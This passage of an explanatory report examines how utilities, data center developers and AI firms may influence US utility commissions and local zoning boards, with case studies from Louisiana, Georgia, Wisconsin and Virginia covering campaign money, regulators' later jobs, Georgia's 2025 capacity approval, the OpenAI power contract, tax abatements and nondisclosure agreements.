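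Companies can also reward regulators with later jobs. Suppose a commissioner earns $130,000 a year and could earn $330,000 a year as a utility's lobbyist for five years after leaving office. If friendly votes raised the chance of getting that job by 10 percentage points, those votes would be worth an expected $100,000 to the commissioner, and none of it would appear in campaign finance reports.

The hope of a future industry job can also make regulators tougher. A company that hires a former commissioner to handle its rate cases wants someone who understands them, and asking utilities difficult questions in public is a good way for a commissioner to show that understanding.

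Moves between regulatory commissions and industry have long been common in the federal government. In 1981 the economist Ross Eckert published a count of former members of the federal commissions that regulated railroads, airlines and broadcasting. About half had gone on to jobs connected with the industry, while about a fifth had come from such jobs. The count doesn't measure whether anyone voted differently in the hope of getting one.

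There is less evidence on state utility commissions. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis mention the perception of a revolving door as one possible reason for utilities' high returns, but they don't measure it. Van Orden's model includes job offers, but the statistical tests cover only campaign money. Even counting revolving-door cases is hard, as Patrick O'Connell's mixed career in New Mexico shows.

Data center companies give former commissioners more places to work, and one Georgia commissioner has already moved to one. Cloud companies negotiate with utilities in many states, so someone who knows how a commission reaches its decisions could be very valuable to them.

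The chair of Louisiana's commission took a federal energy post before the commission voted on gas plants for a Meta data center. A commissioner who also has a federal job may want to please an employer that favors building data centers quickly, regardless of the effect on Louisiana customers' bills. That would be a conflict of interest, but not capture unless Meta or the utility helped arrange the job or used it to influence the vote.

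Politicians who receive utilities' money can also decide who holds jobs in utility regulation. Van Orden gives the example of Florida, where utilities give legislators millions of dollars. The legislature limited how long the state's consumer advocate could serve, which removed J. R. Kelly, who had represented customers in rate cases. Kelly's successor, a former business lobbyist, helped settle the largest rate increase in Florida Power & Light's history.

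### Utilities' money in Louisiana

Most utilities can't contribute directly to their regulators' campaigns, because governors and legislators appoint most commissioners. Some states that elect commissioners prohibit these contributions, but Louisiana allows them. Its commissioners may also talk privately with the utilities they regulate whenever they like, according to Floodlight's *Private calls and campaign cash*.

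Estimates of these direct gifts vary widely. Van Orden found that utilities gave to commissioners in only two states, Louisiana and Oklahoma, for a total of $102,274 over 16 years. Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, counted at least $13.5 million since 2014 from power companies and fossil fuel interests to elected commissioners in ten states, about 35 percent of all direct contributions of $250 or more. The estimates differ partly because Floodlight covered later years and included oil and gas donors. They also depend on whether gifts from executives and their families are counted. Floodlight attributes about $350,000 over a decade to the utility Entergy Louisiana, its executives and their relatives, more than three times what Van Orden found for all utilities in both states.

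Two of the five seats on Louisiana's commission were open in November 2026. Stephanie Hilferty, a Republican state representative, ran in District 1, which is mostly suburban New Orleans. Fernelius (2026) reported in *Public Service Commission candidate has received more than $100K from state-regulated utilities* that she raised more than $137,000 from energy and water utilities and their executives.

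Hilferty won (McEwen and Tesfaye, 2026, *Louisiana PSC election results*), but this does not show that the utilities' money decided the race, because donors linked to utilities had also backed Hilferty's main Republican rival, John Young. *Utility-linked donors back candidates for Louisiana’s utility seats* (Energy and Policy Institute, 2026) examined contributions up to April 16, before the party primaries. It found that Young had taken about 29 percent of his money from people and groups connected with utilities, including the chief executive of the utility Cleco. The only Democrat in the race, a retired teacher, was relying on a personal loan of $20,000.

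The institute, which is critical of utilities, defined utility-linked donors broadly, including lawyers, lobbyists and retired employees. But a law firm that works for Entergy may have other reasons to support a candidate. The institute counted about $124,000 in utility-linked gifts to all the candidates.

In District 5, Republican John Atkins won the seat of a term-limited Democrat. Atkins had promised not to accept money from the utilities he would regulate, and his campaign returned $1,000 to American Electric Power and $2,500 to a water company. He still received $42,200 from people and firms connected to utilities, including a former chief executive of Entergy New Orleans. That was about 9 percent of his funds, and another 16 percent came from the oil and gas industry, whose in-state pipelines the commission also regulates.

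Both winners say they will protect customers from the cost of data centers. During the campaign, Hilferty called data center construction in Louisiana positive but said the commission had to make sure other customers weren't paying for it. Atkins told Alford and Jacobs (2026), in *‘LaPolitics’ Q&A*, that electric bills were rising at an unsustainable rate.

### Utilities give less in Wisconsin and Michigan

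In Wisconsin, the governor appoints the commissioners and the state senate confirms them. Van Orden's results suggest that utilities there would gain by giving to candidates for governor and state senate, especially in 2026, with a governor's race and billions of dollars of new power plants at stake. But *Despite high stakes for energy future, Wisconsin's utilities scale back campaign spending* (Kiefer, 2026) reports that, as of October, the state's largest utilities were on track to give less than in other recent years with a governor's race. Their giving peaked at $421,000 in 2024. More of it now goes to candidates for the legislature, and Democrats' share has grown.

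Even the peak is small compared with the roughly $2.3 million a year that one Wisconsin utility would gain from the higher return on equity it is requesting.

Michigan's two big utilities, DTE Energy and Consumers Energy, also cut their political committees' spending, according to MIRS, a political news service there. Candidates had been criticizing them over rate increases, unreliable service and their dealings with data center companies. Some candidates now advertise that they refuse utilities' money.

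If politicians think taking a utility's money will lose them votes, utilities' disclosed gifts will fall even when the companies have more to gain. That fits Peltzman's view that officials weigh an industry's support against customers' anger. But disclosed gifts can also fall because the money has moved to nonprofit groups that don't have to name their donors. Floodlight's $13.5 million figure and Van Orden's data both leave out this dark money, so both declines are weak evidence that utilities are trying less hard to influence their regulators.

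### AI firms' money has mostly gone elsewhere

AI firms have also formed political committees, mainly to influence laws about AI. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes strict state regulation of AI and concentrates on Congress and state legislatures. Meta also started committees in 2025, one for state races around the country and another for California. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

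These sums are far larger than anything the utilities gave in Louisiana or Wisconsin, but little of the money seems likely to have gone to races for commission, county or city offices, which have no power over AI law. In Louisiana, the only AI-linked gift the Energy and Policy Institute identified before the primary was $500 to Hilferty from a lobbying firm whose clients include Meta, which is building a $27 billion data center in the state. The firm has other clients, so the gift may have had nothing to do with Meta.

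Industry supplied only part of the outside money in the 2026 commission races. Krugman reports that consumer and environmental groups also took more interest in these races.

AI firms may give little to commission candidates because utilities with the same interests already donate. Entergy profits from the plants it builds for Meta, so both companies want the commission to approve them, and Meta benefits from any influence Entergy has without paying for it. That benefit lasts only while the two companies want the same decision, so if AI firms ever start giving heavily, it will probably be over a dispute with utilities about a large-load tariff.

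Local boards differ because the allies there are often construction firms and landowners. Data center developers have already backed candidates in one local contest, the Salt River Project election. Local races are also cheap. A county board candidate might spend $20,000 on a campaign, so a developer could match that in fifty races for $1 million.

Large committees can also influence officials through the mere threat of spending, as in Besley and Coate's model. A county official who has read about a $100 million AI fund may worry about becoming its next target, even if the fund has never entered a county race.

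### Evidence that would settle it

Van Orden's data end in 2015, and commissions have decided many rate cases since, so a researcher could extend the study and look again at the exempt companies and the states with caps. The Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision provides a second natural experiment. It let companies pay for their own campaign advertising in states that had prohibited it, though they still couldn't give directly to candidates there. If political money raises allowed returns, returns in those states should have risen compared with states where such advertising was already legal.

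The best way to test whether future jobs influence votes is to compare commissioners who sat on the same case, since they heard the same evidence. A researcher could list every state commissioner since 2000, record each one's next job, and compare the votes of those who went to work for a utility or data center company with their colleagues' votes. A steady difference would prove little, because someone who always sympathized with utilities might both vote for them and later join one. A difference that appeared only in a commissioner's last year would be more suspicious. However, the study would need hundreds of divided votes, and many commission votes are unanimous.

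The first step is to measure what share of AI firms' political money goes to candidates for commissions and for county and city offices. Committees report to federal, state and local agencies in different formats, so someone would have to sort their payments by the office each candidate sought. If that share is close to zero, the money can't explain much about those bodies' decisions so far, and any influence AI firms have must come through utilities, jobs or direct dealings with officials.

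In Louisiana, Hilferty and Atkins will take their seats as commissioners in January 2027 and vote on the same requests for new power plants. If Hilferty approves plants or contract terms that Atkins rejects, the utilities' money will look more influential, though with only two commissioners to compare, an honest difference of opinion could also explain the split.

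## Does public attention undo industry influence in utility commissions

Georgia's utility commission went from obscurity to the center of state politics in little more than a year. Voters removed two of its five members in 2025 and gave control to the other party in 2026. Public attention probably helped household customers get better terms when OpenAI arranged to buy power there. But it didn't stop the outgoing commission from approving $16.5 billion of new power plants and batteries, mostly for data centers, and the new majority will find those approvals hard to undo.

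### Years without an election

Georgia's utility commissioners must each live in a different district, but the whole state votes on every seat. A lawsuit filed in 2020 argued that this method kept Black voters from electing the commissioners they preferred. A federal judge struck the method down in August 2022, which halted elections, but an appeals court later reversed the ruling, according to Axios' *2025 elections* (2025). No commissioner faced voters between the 2020 election cycle and 2025. Republican Fitz Johnson, whom the governor appointed in 2021, served four years before running. Republican Tricia Pridemore was due to run in 2024, but legislators extended her term, as Swartz (2026) reports in *Longtime GOP utility regulator to leave post early*.

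The all-Republican commission approved six rate increases for Georgia Power in about three years, adding an average of $43 a month to household bills (Swartz and Wickert, 2026, *Outside groups are spending millions to back GOP candidate for Georgia PSC*). By November 2025 a typical household was paying more than $175 a month, roughly a third more than before the increases.

Nobody could vote the commissioners out when they approved the increases, but a commission facing regular elections would probably have had to approve some of them too. Natural gas prices had jumped across the country, and an earlier commission had let Georgia Power start building two nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle that came in far over budget. Regular elections might still have led the commission to trim the company's profit or spread out the increases.

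In July 2025, the commission and Georgia Power agreed to freeze base rates through 2028. The commissioners cite the freeze as evidence that they protected customers. It is also the earliest sign that public attention had an effect, since it came four months before an election. A separate deal in 2026 cut the average household's bill by about $4 a month, less than a tenth of the earlier increases. Krugman (2026) argues in *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren't Likely to Last* that the cut may be temporary.

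### Low turnout did not save the incumbents

Two seats were on the ballot in November 2025. Peter Hubbard, a clean energy advocate, beat Fitz Johnson, and Alicia Johnson, a health care consultant, beat Tim Echols, who had served since 2011. Amy (2025) reports in *Democrats had such a big election night they even booted Republicans out* that both winners were Democrats and took nearly 63 percent of the vote. About 1.5 million people voted, around 30 percent of the 2024 presidential turnout.

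In Anzia's theory, a small electorate helps organized groups, and Georgia Power's critics were organized too. Environmental groups led by Georgia Conservation Voters spent more than $3 million on the two races. The off-cycle date may have made the commission more visible, because no governor or senator was on the ballot to compete for attention. The election was close to the single-issue kind that Besley and Coate thought would favor customers.

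Republicans called the result a fluke, because mayoral elections in Atlanta and other cities had drawn Democrats to the polls. Uneven turnout could explain the result. Georgia's voters split almost evenly between the two parties in the 2024 presidential election. With an even split and nobody switching sides, Democrats would have won 63 percent if 38 percent of their presidential voters had come back and only 22 percent of the Republicans' had.

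Democrats also carried Columbia County, a suburb of Augusta that Trump had won by 62 to 37. The same difference in turnout would have brought the county to a tie even if no Republicans had changed their minds, so the result doesn't prove that they did. Anger about bills could also explain why Democrats were keener to vote. The 2025 election alone can't separate these causes.

The defeat also does not show that the industry had captured the old commission. Voters whose bills rise by a third may well punish commissioners who did everything properly. Hubbard says the commission "rubber-stamped" Georgia Power's plans, but he was running against its members. Stronger evidence would have to come from the commission's decisions, and it made the biggest one six weeks after the election.

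### The approval of December 2025

Georgia Power had asked the commission to certify 9,885 megawatts of new capacity, more than double what all four reactors at Plant Vogtle can generate. Certification would let the company start building. Perkins Coie's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion*, a law firm's account of the case, gives the main steps:

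1. In November 2025 the commission's staff advised certifying 30 to 40 percent of the request. Signed contracts with data centers supported only a minority of the capacity, and customers might have to pay for plants that nobody needed.
2. On December 10 the staff and Georgia Power signed an agreement to certify all of it.
3. On December 19 the commissioners adopted the agreement unanimously, days before Hubbard and Alicia Johnson took office.

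According to *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers*, a statement by the environmental group NRDC, the commission's staff had initially favored approving about 3,000 megawatts and making the rest conditional on firm commitments from data centers. The staff had also warned that the full plan could eventually add $20 or more to a household's monthly bill. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power, PSC staff strike deal to allow historic data center expansion* (2025) reported that the staff's reversal became public 90 minutes before the hearings began.

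In return, Georgia Power promised to use money from data centers to put at least $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on household bills from 2029 to 2031. Bills could still rise under this promise. If a monthly bill would otherwise have gone up by $20, the company could keep its promise by raising it $11.50. The commission will have to estimate what bills would otherwise have been.

Georgia Power will own about 7,065 megawatts of the capacity, earn a return on it, and buy the rest from other companies. The staff had wanted it to buy more and own less. Construction will cost an estimated $16.5 billion, and customers could pay $50 billion to $60 billion over several decades.

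NRDC complained that defeated commissioners who "will never have to answer to voters" had pushed the plan through. But the three Republicans who stayed on the commission had voted for it too. If they had voted the same way in January, the plan would have passed 3–2 even with both newcomers opposed. A delay might still have changed the terms, because the newcomers could have questioned witnesses and pressed for more concessions.

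Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the staff's first advice is a reasonable measure of the public interest, and the final decision was far from it, in the direction Georgia Power wanted. The cause is unknown because the negotiations were private. The staff may have thought the company's promise was worth the extra risk, or the company or the commissioners may have pressed them to settle. The commission has usually stuck closely to such agreements, so the important decision was probably made before the public hearing started.

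The plan has looked less speculative since August 2026, when the staff approved a contract for OpenAI to take up to 3,200 megawatts, about a third of the capacity certified in December. But OpenAI will take the power in phases between 2028 and 2032, and it will be years before anyone knows whether the other expected customers turn up.

### The OpenAI contract

The commission's main defense is the rules it adopted in 2025 for customers that plan to use 100 megawatts or more. The rules let Georgia Power require minimum payments and longer contracts from these customers. The commission's staff then have 30 days to object to any contract that doesn't adequately protect other customers from the cost. "In Georgia, data centers pay their own way," said Jason Shaw, the commission's Republican chair, in Metro Atlanta CEO's *Chairman Shaw, Commissioner Pridemore Address Data Center Issues in Letter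 to FERC* (2026). Commissioner Pridemore said other states saw Georgia's approach as the answer.

Georgia Power had six contracts approved under these rules without a staff objection. The seventh was for OpenAI's planned $20 billion campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, which would be the largest electricity user in the state. Georgia Power filed the 100-page unsigned contract on July 15, 2026 (The Current (2026), *State regulator reviews OpenAI Georgia Power contract*). On August 13, the day before the deadline, the commission's director of utilities said the staff would object unless the terms changed (Kann (2026), *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*). Georgia Power then postponed the start of the 25-year agreement, which gave both sides 12 more days to negotiate (Skibell (2026), *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*).

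They settled on August 26, about an hour before the new deadline. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026) describes the terms:

- **Early exit.** If OpenAI or another data center operator ends its contract early, Georgia Power won't make other customers cover the lost revenue.
- **Bills.** The company raised its promise of downward pressure from $8.50 to $15 a month.
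- **Disclosure.** It will publish a summary of each large contract, and report twice a year on how its data center customers are performing.

Suppose a data center pays $100 million a year towards plants built for it and then closes. Georgia Power could previously have asked the commission to spread the missing $100 million over its other customers. Under the first term of the agreement, its shareholders would lose the money until it found another buyer. The second term is worth $6.50 a month for three years, or $234 in total, to a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, if the company keeps its promise.

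According to The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026), commissioners from both parties supported the agreement, and Georgia Conservation Voters said it might be the cutting edge of data center regulation if the commission is willing to enforce it in 2028. In Winckler's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*, a press release from two environmental groups, Maggie Shober points to gaps, asking what happens if a data center stays but needs less power than planned, and how Georgia Power calculates the cost of serving it.

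Outsiders can't answer either question because the public version of the contract is entirely redacted, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator* (2026). Georgia Power also redacted the other six in full, claiming they contain trade secrets. Anyone who wants to check Shaw's claim about data centers therefore has to trust the staff, who have read the contracts. The rules leave approval to the staff, so the elected commissioners did not vote on the OpenAI contract. Even replacing every commissioner would not give voters a direct say over these contracts.

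This episode is still the best evidence from Georgia that public attention can change a decision. Republicans held the majority throughout, yet customers got better terms than in December. By then two Democrats were asking questions in public, and one of them, Hubbard, was running for reelection. But a contract this large would have justified closer scrutiny in any year. Part of the improvement may also have come from sharing costs with more data centers. Georgia Power's chief executive attributes the company's higher savings estimate to growth, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI data center moves forward*.

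### A new job and unnamed donors

Pridemore told the governor on August 18 that she would resign on September 4, four months before her term ended. By mid-September she was executive vice president of energy, regulatory and policy at DC BLOX, according to Raw Story's *Republican ditches elected gig for role at data center contractor* (2026). DC BLOX has 23 data centers operating or in development across six southeastern states, including Georgia.

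The commission regulates utilities, not the companies that build data centers, so Raw Story, a left-leaning outlet, overstates the connection when it describes DC BLOX as a company that Pridemore once oversaw. The commission's decisions do affect how much power those companies can get, and at what price. It is hard to test whether the prospect of a job influenced Pridemore's votes, because her colleagues voted for the December expansion too. She had also long supported building gas and nuclear plants, so she might have voted the same way regardless.

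The governor gave the seat to Stan Wise, a Republican who had already served on the commission for more than two decades (Swartz and Kann 2026, *Gov. Kemp picks familiar face to replace PSC regulator*). Wise's early resignation in 2018 had created the vacancy that Pridemore filled.

The November 2026 election for that seat drew most of the outside money. By late October, outside groups had put $3.1 million into the two commission races, and pro-industry groups were outspending clean energy groups by four to one. More than $2.5 million went to support the Republican candidate, Josh Tolbert, an engineer. That money came through Powering Georgia's Future, a group whose only listed backer was Competence Matters, a nonprofit formed in late July. As of that report, Competence Matters had disclosed no donors. *Unnamed donors pump money into Georgia Public Service Commission race* (Landers, 2026)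 also describes secret funders.

The gap seems to have narrowed before the vote. Total spending passed $5 million, including more than $3 million from pro-industry groups backing Tolbert, while climate groups raised more than $2 million for Democratic candidates (Swartz 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*). Tolbert lost to Shelia Edwards, a Democrat, and Hubbard beat Fitz Johnson again.

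Tolbert's defeat shows that a well-funded campaign can fail when voters are already angry, as Peltzman's model would predict. It doesn't show that the money had no effect, since he might have lost by more without it. The race is weaker evidence about AI firms in particular, because the donors could be data center companies, gas suppliers, builders or people who wanted an engineer on the commission.

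### What the new majority can change

Democrats will hold three of the five seats from January 2027, their first majority in more than 20 years. Their powers differ from one decision to the next:

| Decision | Where it stands | What the new majority could do |
|---|---|---|
| 9,885 megawatts of new capacity | Certified in December 2025 | Decide how customers share the cost |
| Seven data center contracts | Approved by the staff | Hold Georgia Power to its promises |
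| Future data center contracts | Staff review them under the 2025 rules | Tighten the rules or require a vote of the commissioners |
| Secrecy | Georgia Power redacts whole contracts | Demand fuller summaries, within trade secret law |
| Rates from 2029 to 2031 | Rate case due in 2028 | Set the return on equity and divide costs among customers |

Hubbard accepts that some decisions are permanent, saying in 95.5 WSB's *New Democratic majority on Georgia PSC could bring changes to utility bills* (2026) that the majority "can't un-ring the bell of Plant Vogtle". He wants data centers to cover all the additional costs they cause. Some of the plants certified in December are also moving ahead with federal loans, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power gets largest federal energy loan to aid data center expansion* (2026). Canary Media reports that the new members are targeting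 the gas expansion, so the commission might try to withdraw approval for plants that are not yet under way. Georgia Power would then probably ask customers to pay for what it had already spent, and investors might demand higher returns.

The majority could probably do most for households by changing how costs are split between data centers and other customers. If half of the $16.5 billion is shareholders' money, cutting the allowed return on equity by half a percentage point would save customers about $41 million in the first year, and less each year after that as the plants lose value. Over 40 years this might come to $800 million. If data centers paid 90 percent of a total bill of $50 billion instead of 70 percent, other customers would save $10 billion. Very few voters would follow the accounting that determines whether the share is 70 or 90 percent. Quast's telephone study suggests that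 elected commissioners may be most generous to companies in decisions of this kind.

A newly elected Georgia commissioner has already called for a moratorium on new data centers (WSB-TV 2026, *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium*). The commission can't impose one, though it could make power harder to get. Experts interviewed for Law360's *Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers* expect tougher rules but think legal limits and slow planning will weaken their effect at first. Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, reported strong profits the week of the election, partly because of data centers (Swartz 2026, *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings*).

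### Power bills or a party wave

The Democrats' success in 2025 did not depend on low turnout or on mayoral races in Atlanta, contrary to one Republican objection. Hubbard beat Fitz Johnson in that off-cycle election and again in the 2026 general election, when far more people voted.

But 2026 was also a very good year for Democrats, who swept Georgia's statewide offices on the same night. Many people may have chosen Hubbard and Edwards because of their party, knowing nothing about the commission. If so, the election is weak evidence that the public was paying attention to it, and a good Republican year could reverse the result for reasons unrelated to electricity.

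Party alone doesn't fully explain results elsewhere. Krugman reports that Democrats won some commission races in Republican states. But in Louisiana, both winners were Republicans who had promised to keep data center costs off other customers' bills, much as Georgia's Democrats did. Where candidates of both parties make that promise, counting seats by party will miss some of the effect of public attention.

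Arizona is the closest comparison with Georgia. Its five commissioners also run statewide, and its largest utility is also seeking higher rates in a region that attracts data centers. Unlike Georgia, Arizona never stopped holding commission elections. Voters chose Republicans in 2022 and 2024, and by 2025 Republicans held all five seats. Regular elections don't guarantee turnover when few people pay attention, or when voters are content with the commissioners they have.

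Two seats on Arizona's commission were up for election in November 2026, so Republicans were certain to keep their majority. Energy and water issues helped Democrats win in the state that month, according to Inside Climate News. Because commissioners serve staggered terms, even a strong public reaction can take two elections to change who controls a commission, as it did in Georgia, and a utility can win approval for many plants in the meantime.

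Arizona's commissioners may also respond to public anger without losing their seats, as Parinandi and Hitt's study suggests. The pending Arizona Public Service case is therefore a better guide to the effect of public attention than the election. One could compare the share of its request that the company wins with the share it won in earlier cases, when bills were a smaller political issue.

Legislators can also respond to public attention by giving voters less say, as Alabama's did the year after Georgia's 2025 election upset. Voting rules can weaken its effect too, as weighting votes by acreage probably did in the Salt River Project's race for president.

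### How long attention might last

Public attention in Georgia has continued after one election, the rate freeze and the small cut in bills. It may fade once bills have been stable for a while, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis's findings suggest that commissions then become more generous to utilities. Nationally, familiarity with utility regulators rose little or not at all between 2025 and 2026 in the Ipsos surveys.

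The new majority should last longer than the public's interest in it. Commissioners serve six-year terms, and Alicia Johnson's runs to the end of 2030, so the Democrats should still have three votes in the 2028 rate case. A resignation could change that, because the governor fills vacancies. The twice-yearly reports on data centers could also help, since reporters and consumer groups can use them even when public interest is low. How useful they are will depend on how much Georgia Power puts in them.

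### What would settle the question

Georgia's electric cooperatives make it possible to separate anger about bills from party loyalty. The commission doesn't set their rates, but their customers vote for commissioners. A researcher could compare neighboring precincts on either side of the boundary between Georgia Power and a cooperative, and measure how far Hubbard and Edwards ran ahead of other Democrats on the same ballot. If bills drove the result, their lead should be larger on Georgia Power's side. The comparison would be imperfect, since some cooperative customers told reporters in 2025 that they were voting against Georgia Power anyway.

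Finding out whether the industry had undue influence would require looking at decisions over a longer period. For every large case since about 2015, including the new majority's cases through 2030, a researcher could record how far the final order moved towards the utility's request from the staff's first recommendation, made before any settlement talks. A persistent move towards the utility that shrank after 2025 would suggest that attention had reduced the industry's influence. The researcher would still need to learn why the staff changed their minds, perhaps from emails and notes obtained under public records law. Comparing Georgia with southern states whose commissions drew less attention would help rule out changes that were happening everywhere.

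The 2028 rate case will be the most informative single decision. Georgia Power will have to prove its claimed $15 of downward pressure, and the commission will have to divide the cost of the new plants between data centers and everyone else. If the Democrats accept the company's figures with little change, replacing the commissioners will have mattered less than voters hoped. If they assign much more of the cost to data centers than the old commission's staff would have, public attention will have made a difference, though one that most customers never notice on their bills.

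## Whom do zoning boards and local councils favor

Georgia's utility commissioners can raise the price of power for data centers, but county boards and city councils decide whether anyone may build one on a particular site. These local bodies seem to favor developers while only a few officials know about a project, and to pay far more attention to the neighbors once the whole town knows. By then it is often too late to stop the project. Most of the evidence comes from individual American towns, so it is better evidence of how this happens than of how often it does.

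### From the land option to the appeal

The order varies, but a large project usually goes through these stages:

1. **Land option.** The developer pays a landowner a fee for the right to buy the land later at a fixed price, sometimes through a shell company whose name reveals nothing.
2. **Private talks.** The developer meets the mayor, the economic development office and the utility, and often asks them to sign nondisclosure agreements.
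3. **Application.** The developer asks for a rezoning. The application is normally a public record, though it may not name the company that will use the building.
4. **Hearing and vote.** The town advertises the planning commission's hearing, and the council votes later.
5. **Development agreement.** The council signs a contract on matters such as noise, roads and water, often with a tax abatement, which cuts the taxes the project will pay.
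6. **Appeal.** Opponents can sue, usually over procedure, and in some places they can petition for a referendum. A developer whose application fails can sue too.

Most residents first hear of a project when the application or the notice appears, by which time the developer and the mayor may have been talking for a year. Massachusetts towns must publish a notice at least 14 days before a zoning hearing and write to the owners of neighboring land, as Einstein, Palmer and Glick explain in *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019). Around a site of several hundred acres, those owners might be a handful of farmers.

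The option also makes the landowner a local ally of the developer. Suppose 300 acres are worth $10,000 an acre as farmland and the option price is $50,000 an acre. The owner gains $12 million if the council rezones the land and almost nothing if it refuses. The developer might have paid only $150,000 for the option, so it can afford to hold options in several counties and see which council moves fastest.

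### What a tax abatement costs

Suppose a data center and its equipment are worth $1 billion and the local property tax rate is 1 percent. The full tax would be $10 million a year. If the council waives three quarters of it for ten years, the town collects $25 million instead of $100 million (less in practice, because computers lose value quickly). The farmland that the data center replaced would have brought in $300,000.

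Whether the $75 million was a giveaway depends on what the developer would have done without it. The town is nearly $25 million better off if the developer would have gone elsewhere, but it has lost $75 million if the developer would have come anyway. Only the developer knows which is true, and it has a strong incentive to say it would go elsewhere.

Tax breaks seem to attract data centers. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study by JLARC, the state legislature's research agency, names Virginia's tax incentive as one reason Northern Virginia became the world's largest data center market. But it also names cheap power, a strong fiber network, available land and nearby customers, so it is uncertain how much the incentive contributed.

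Voters have started to object to the tax deals as well as the buildings. In Independence, Missouri, opponents of a tax break for a data center petitioned for a referendum in March 2026. The city said its charter didn't allow one on that subject, and a judge agreed, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Two weeks later, voters ousted council members who had supported the tax break, KCUR (2026) reported.

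Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by 2,710 to 1,371 that the city must ask them before it creates any large tax incremental district. The city pays for roads and sewers in such a district and recovers the money from the new taxes the project generates. In *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, Krawczyk describes the vote as a response to construction that residents didn't want.

### Growth coalitions and homeowners

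Researchers in two traditions give opposite accounts of local land politics. The sociologists John Logan and Harvey Molotch argued in *Urban Fortunes* (1987) that a "growth machine" runs most American cities. Landowners, builders, banks and others whose wealth depends on local land take the most interest in local government. They may disagree on other issues, but they all want denser and more profitable use of land. Newspapers and utilities join them because newcomers become their customers. Most residents value their neighborhood as a place to live, and they rarely organize until a project threatens it.

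The evidence for this account comes largely from histories and case studies, which can usually identify the members of a coalition but rarely prove that it changed a vote. A council may approve a project because landowners asked or because it wants the tax revenue, and the minutes would look much the same either way. Data centers also fit the theory imperfectly. A utility gains a huge customer and a few landowners get rich, but shops and newspapers gain little from a building with few employees.

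A coalition could influence a council through campaign donations. Older studies of cities such as Atlanta, St. Louis and Los Angeles found that property businesses were among the main donors to local candidates. As with utilities' gifts, that doesn't show the donations influenced decisions. Los Angeles has since barred developers with major projects awaiting approval from donating to city candidates. A researcher could compare council votes on those projects before and after the ban, much as Van Orden used the 1935 act's repeal.

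Einstein and two colleagues represent the other tradition. They read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings from 2015 to 2017 in 97 cities and towns around Boston, and recorded everyone who spoke about a proposal for more than one home. They then matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter file:

| | People who spoke | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 59 | 51 |
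| Years registered at the same address | 17 | 12 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Share of past elections they voted in | 50% | 27% |

In Arlington, the one town where property records were checked, renters made up 39 percent of the population but 22 percent of the speakers. Across all the towns studied, 63 percent of comments opposed the proposed housing, 15 percent supported it, and the rest were neutral. The imbalance largely persisted when the same towns moved their meetings online.

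To find out whether other residents agreed with the people who commented at meetings, Einstein and colleagues looked at a 2010 referendum on repealing a state law that lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. In the towns they studied, 56 percent of voters chose to keep the law. Even in Cambridge, where 80 percent did, only 40 percent of the comments at meetings supported new housing.

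Older men dominated the meetings, but they were no more likely than other speakers to oppose a project. A town that recruited younger speakers might therefore hear much the same complaints, because the people with a reason to come are those who live near the site. A quarter of opponents' comments were about traffic, and one opponent had paid for his own traffic study, which usually costs thousands of dollars.

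The comparison has a weakness, since the referendum asked about a law and the meetings were about particular buildings. Someone could sincerely support affordable housing in general and oppose a badly placed block of flats. Einstein and colleagues also measured who spoke, not who won, and a board that hears 20 objections may still approve the project.

The two traditions conflict less if they describe different stages of the same process. Landowners, utilities and officials dominate the private talks, which neighbors don't attend, while neighbors dominate the public hearing, where few people other than the developer speak in favor of the project. A nondisclosure agreement matters because it prolongs the private talks.

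### How common secrecy agreements are

The most complete count of nondisclosure agreements between localities and data center companies comes from Virginia. The sociologist Eric Bonds and the student Viktor Newby sent public records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data center and found that 25 of 31 had at least one agreement, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Around Fredericksburg, the agreements often covered the project's size and its energy and water demand, and sometimes the company's name, as Uphaus reports in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*.

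Counts in other states are less complete. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* gives a minimum, but not how many communities refused or were never asked to sign. In Louisiana, a resident asked the mayor and several state legislators about a rumored project. None would answer because they had all signed secrecy agreements, according to Type Investigations (2026). On February 23, 2026, the governor announced that Amazon was building a $12 billion data center there.

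Companies and the officials who sign give several reasons for the secrecy:

- **Custom.** The head of the Little Rock chamber of commerce said such agreements had protected companies' private information for decades, Quartz (2026) reports. They are also common in deals that have nothing to do with data centers, according to NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025).
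- **Competition.** An industry representative told Spotlight PA (2026) that a project's details can reveal a company's business plan.
- **Necessity.** In central Louisiana, the developer Applied Digital required agreements, according to Ralph Hennessy, who runs the local economic development district. Hennessy told NPR that they were legal and that the area needed them to attract investment (NPR's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026)).

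Secrecy also keeps land cheap, since owners would ask for more if they knew that one of the world's richest companies was buying. This is a fair reason to hide the buyer's name until the options are signed, but a poor reason to hide a project's water use from the people who will vote on it.

In March 2026 Microsoft said it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments but would keep them for private land purchases. At an Ohio legislative hearing, Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise, Bisnow reports. Some developers who build for these companies also want the practice to end. Many have signed their own nondisclosure agreements, which stop them from naming the tenant even after they have announced the project.

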